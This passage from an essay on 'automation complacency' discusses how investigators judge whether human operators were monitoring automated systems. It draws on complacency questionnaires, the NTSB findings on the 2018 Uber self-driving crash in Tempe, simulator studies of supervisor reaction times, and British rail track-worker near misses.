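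A researcher can find out what an operator took in by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screen and asking what it showed. An operator who looked at the gauge but cannot give its reading probably did not process it. If she gives the right reading but wrongly thinks it is normal, the problem is her knowledge or her threshold for calling a reading abnormal. An accident investigator can only ask afterwards, when the operator knows what the gauge must have shown and her memory may have changed to match.

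### What questionnaires can add

Questionnaires on complacency potential cover general attitudes to automation, so their scores do not depend on whether a person missed a particular signal. But the scores provide little evidence of what anyone did on a particular day.

Complacency scores are hard to interpret partly because they overlap with other traits. Gawron's review for MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, reports that in the study of 40 undergraduates whose complacency scores tracked their everyday lapses, the scores also correlated with proneness to boredom, at about 0.60. Proneness to boredom and everyday lapses correlated even more strongly with each other, at 0.72. The researchers concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent about automation. These correlations strengthen the suspicion that the complacency scale mostly measures general inattentiveness.

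The newer scale has more direct questions about monitoring. In an online survey of 475 people, answers to these questions correlated at 0.42, ignoring the sign, with how closely respondents said they would monitor automated systems in imagined situations. The older scale had no significant relationship with those answers. But a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation, and both sets of answers were self-reports from the same people in the same survey, which did not observe how they actually monitored a system.

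A questionnaire could at most change what an investigator believes before he considers the miss. Suppose an operator's score raises the chance that she is complacent from 20 per cent to 40. If she then misses a fault on the poor gauge in the constructed example, the chance rises only to 42 per cent. Almost all the evidence against her would be her answers to general questions about machines, which she might have given years earlier. If she had answered after the accident, her answers would be even weaker evidence, since she would know which ones made her look careful.

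### The crash in Tempe

Investigators rarely have a recording of where an operator looked, but they had one for the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road at night. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and she looked up only about a second before the impact.

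In its 2019 report, the NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about "automation complacency". Other contributing factors included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

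The car's design also mattered. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking to switch off while its own system was driving. Vasquez therefore got no useful warning from the car and could detect the danger only by seeing Herzberg herself.

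The video showed the operator looking away, so the NTSB did not have to infer this from the collision. We can judge that a person supervising an experimental car at night should not look down for several seconds at a time without knowing exactly how often they should look at the road. If complacency is defined by the rate of looking, this is about as clear a case as an investigator is likely to find.

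The NTSB did not use that definition. It took the older wording about "self-satisfaction" from Prinzel, according to the human factors expert Green in *Death By Uber 3*. Green calls this kind of explanation "no explanation at all", because nobody can observe self-satisfaction. His objection to the wording is fair, but it does not affect the finding that Vasquez was not watching the road, because the video shows where she looked.

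Looking at the road might not have saved Herzberg. Green argues that many ordinary drivers would have failed to avoid her in such poor light, although he accepts that Vasquez would have had a better chance if she had been watching.

Green also objects that the Tempe police judged Vasquez by the reaction times of people driving ordinary cars. He describes a simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the driver's lane. People who were driving responded in about 0.9 seconds, and people supervising an automated car in about 2.4 seconds. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 27 metres in that extra second and a half. On those figures, a supervisor who looks up one second before an impact has no time to prevent it, and even one who has been watching the road all along needs more warning than a driver does.

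Green attributes such delays to complacency, boredom and low arousal. Complacency then includes slow responses by people who are looking in the right place, but those responses might have other causes. A person supervising an automated car may be slower because her hands and feet are not on the controls, or because she first waits to see whether the car will brake by itself, which is sensible if it nearly always does.

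Another experiment that Green cites, by Fu and colleagues in 2020, raises the same problem. When a simulated car sometimes failed to detect pedestrians, its supervisors braked quickly and avoided them. In a second set of trials, the car detected every pedestrian except the last, and most of the supervisors' cars hit that one. Green concludes that the supervisors had learned to rely on the car and let their vigilance fall. He is probably right, but the only evidence he gives is braking times and collisions. The supervisors might have kept their eyes on the road and trusted the car to stop. If the same group did both sets of trials in that order, they may also have been tired.

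Green reports that Vasquez had travelled the same route 72 times before without incident, and says the NTSB considered this the reason for her inattention. This history makes her behaviour easier to understand. It also suggests a remedy that does not rely on her character, since Uber knew how many uneventful trips its operators made and had a camera in the car. If its managers had regularly reviewed the footage, they could have measured, before anyone was hurt, how often operators looked away.

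Vasquez claimed that she was looking at something for her job, not watching television. Green thinks that whether this is true is the wrong question. He is right when it comes to estimating how likely she was to see a pedestrian, because her eyes were off the road either way. The answer matters more for blame and prevention. If operators had to read a screen while supervising the car, Uber would need to move the screen or give the task to somebody else. A ban on phones would deal only with the television.

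### Asking about risk instead

Innes-Jones proposes speaking of how people perceive and tolerate risk. An inquiry on those terms would focus on the 72 uneventful trips. Investigators would ask how likely the operator thought the car was to fail to detect a pedestrian, what had given her that impression, and whether she had knowingly accepted the danger. An operator who understands the danger and carries on may need different incentives or closer supervision as well as better information.

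Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch studied the safety of people working on lines still open to trains, having counted 71 incidents in 2015 in which moving trains put track workers at risk. According to Aerossurance, the branch examined ten near misses in detail and judged that better risk perception by the person in charge of safety, or by signallers, might have prevented five. It recommended that the company responsible for the track review how it develops leadership and risk perception in the people who lead such work.

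That recommendation is more specific than a call to be less complacent, but investigators still have to establish what people believed, which they cannot learn from a near miss alone. In the case near Doncaster, the team told them what it had expected.

The branch's figures also give a reason to look beyond the workers' beliefs. In more than half of the incidents, conditions on the site had changed from those the planners assumed when they designed the safety arrangements. A leader may perceive the risks in his plan accurately and have no way of knowing that the plan no longer fits the conditions on the track.
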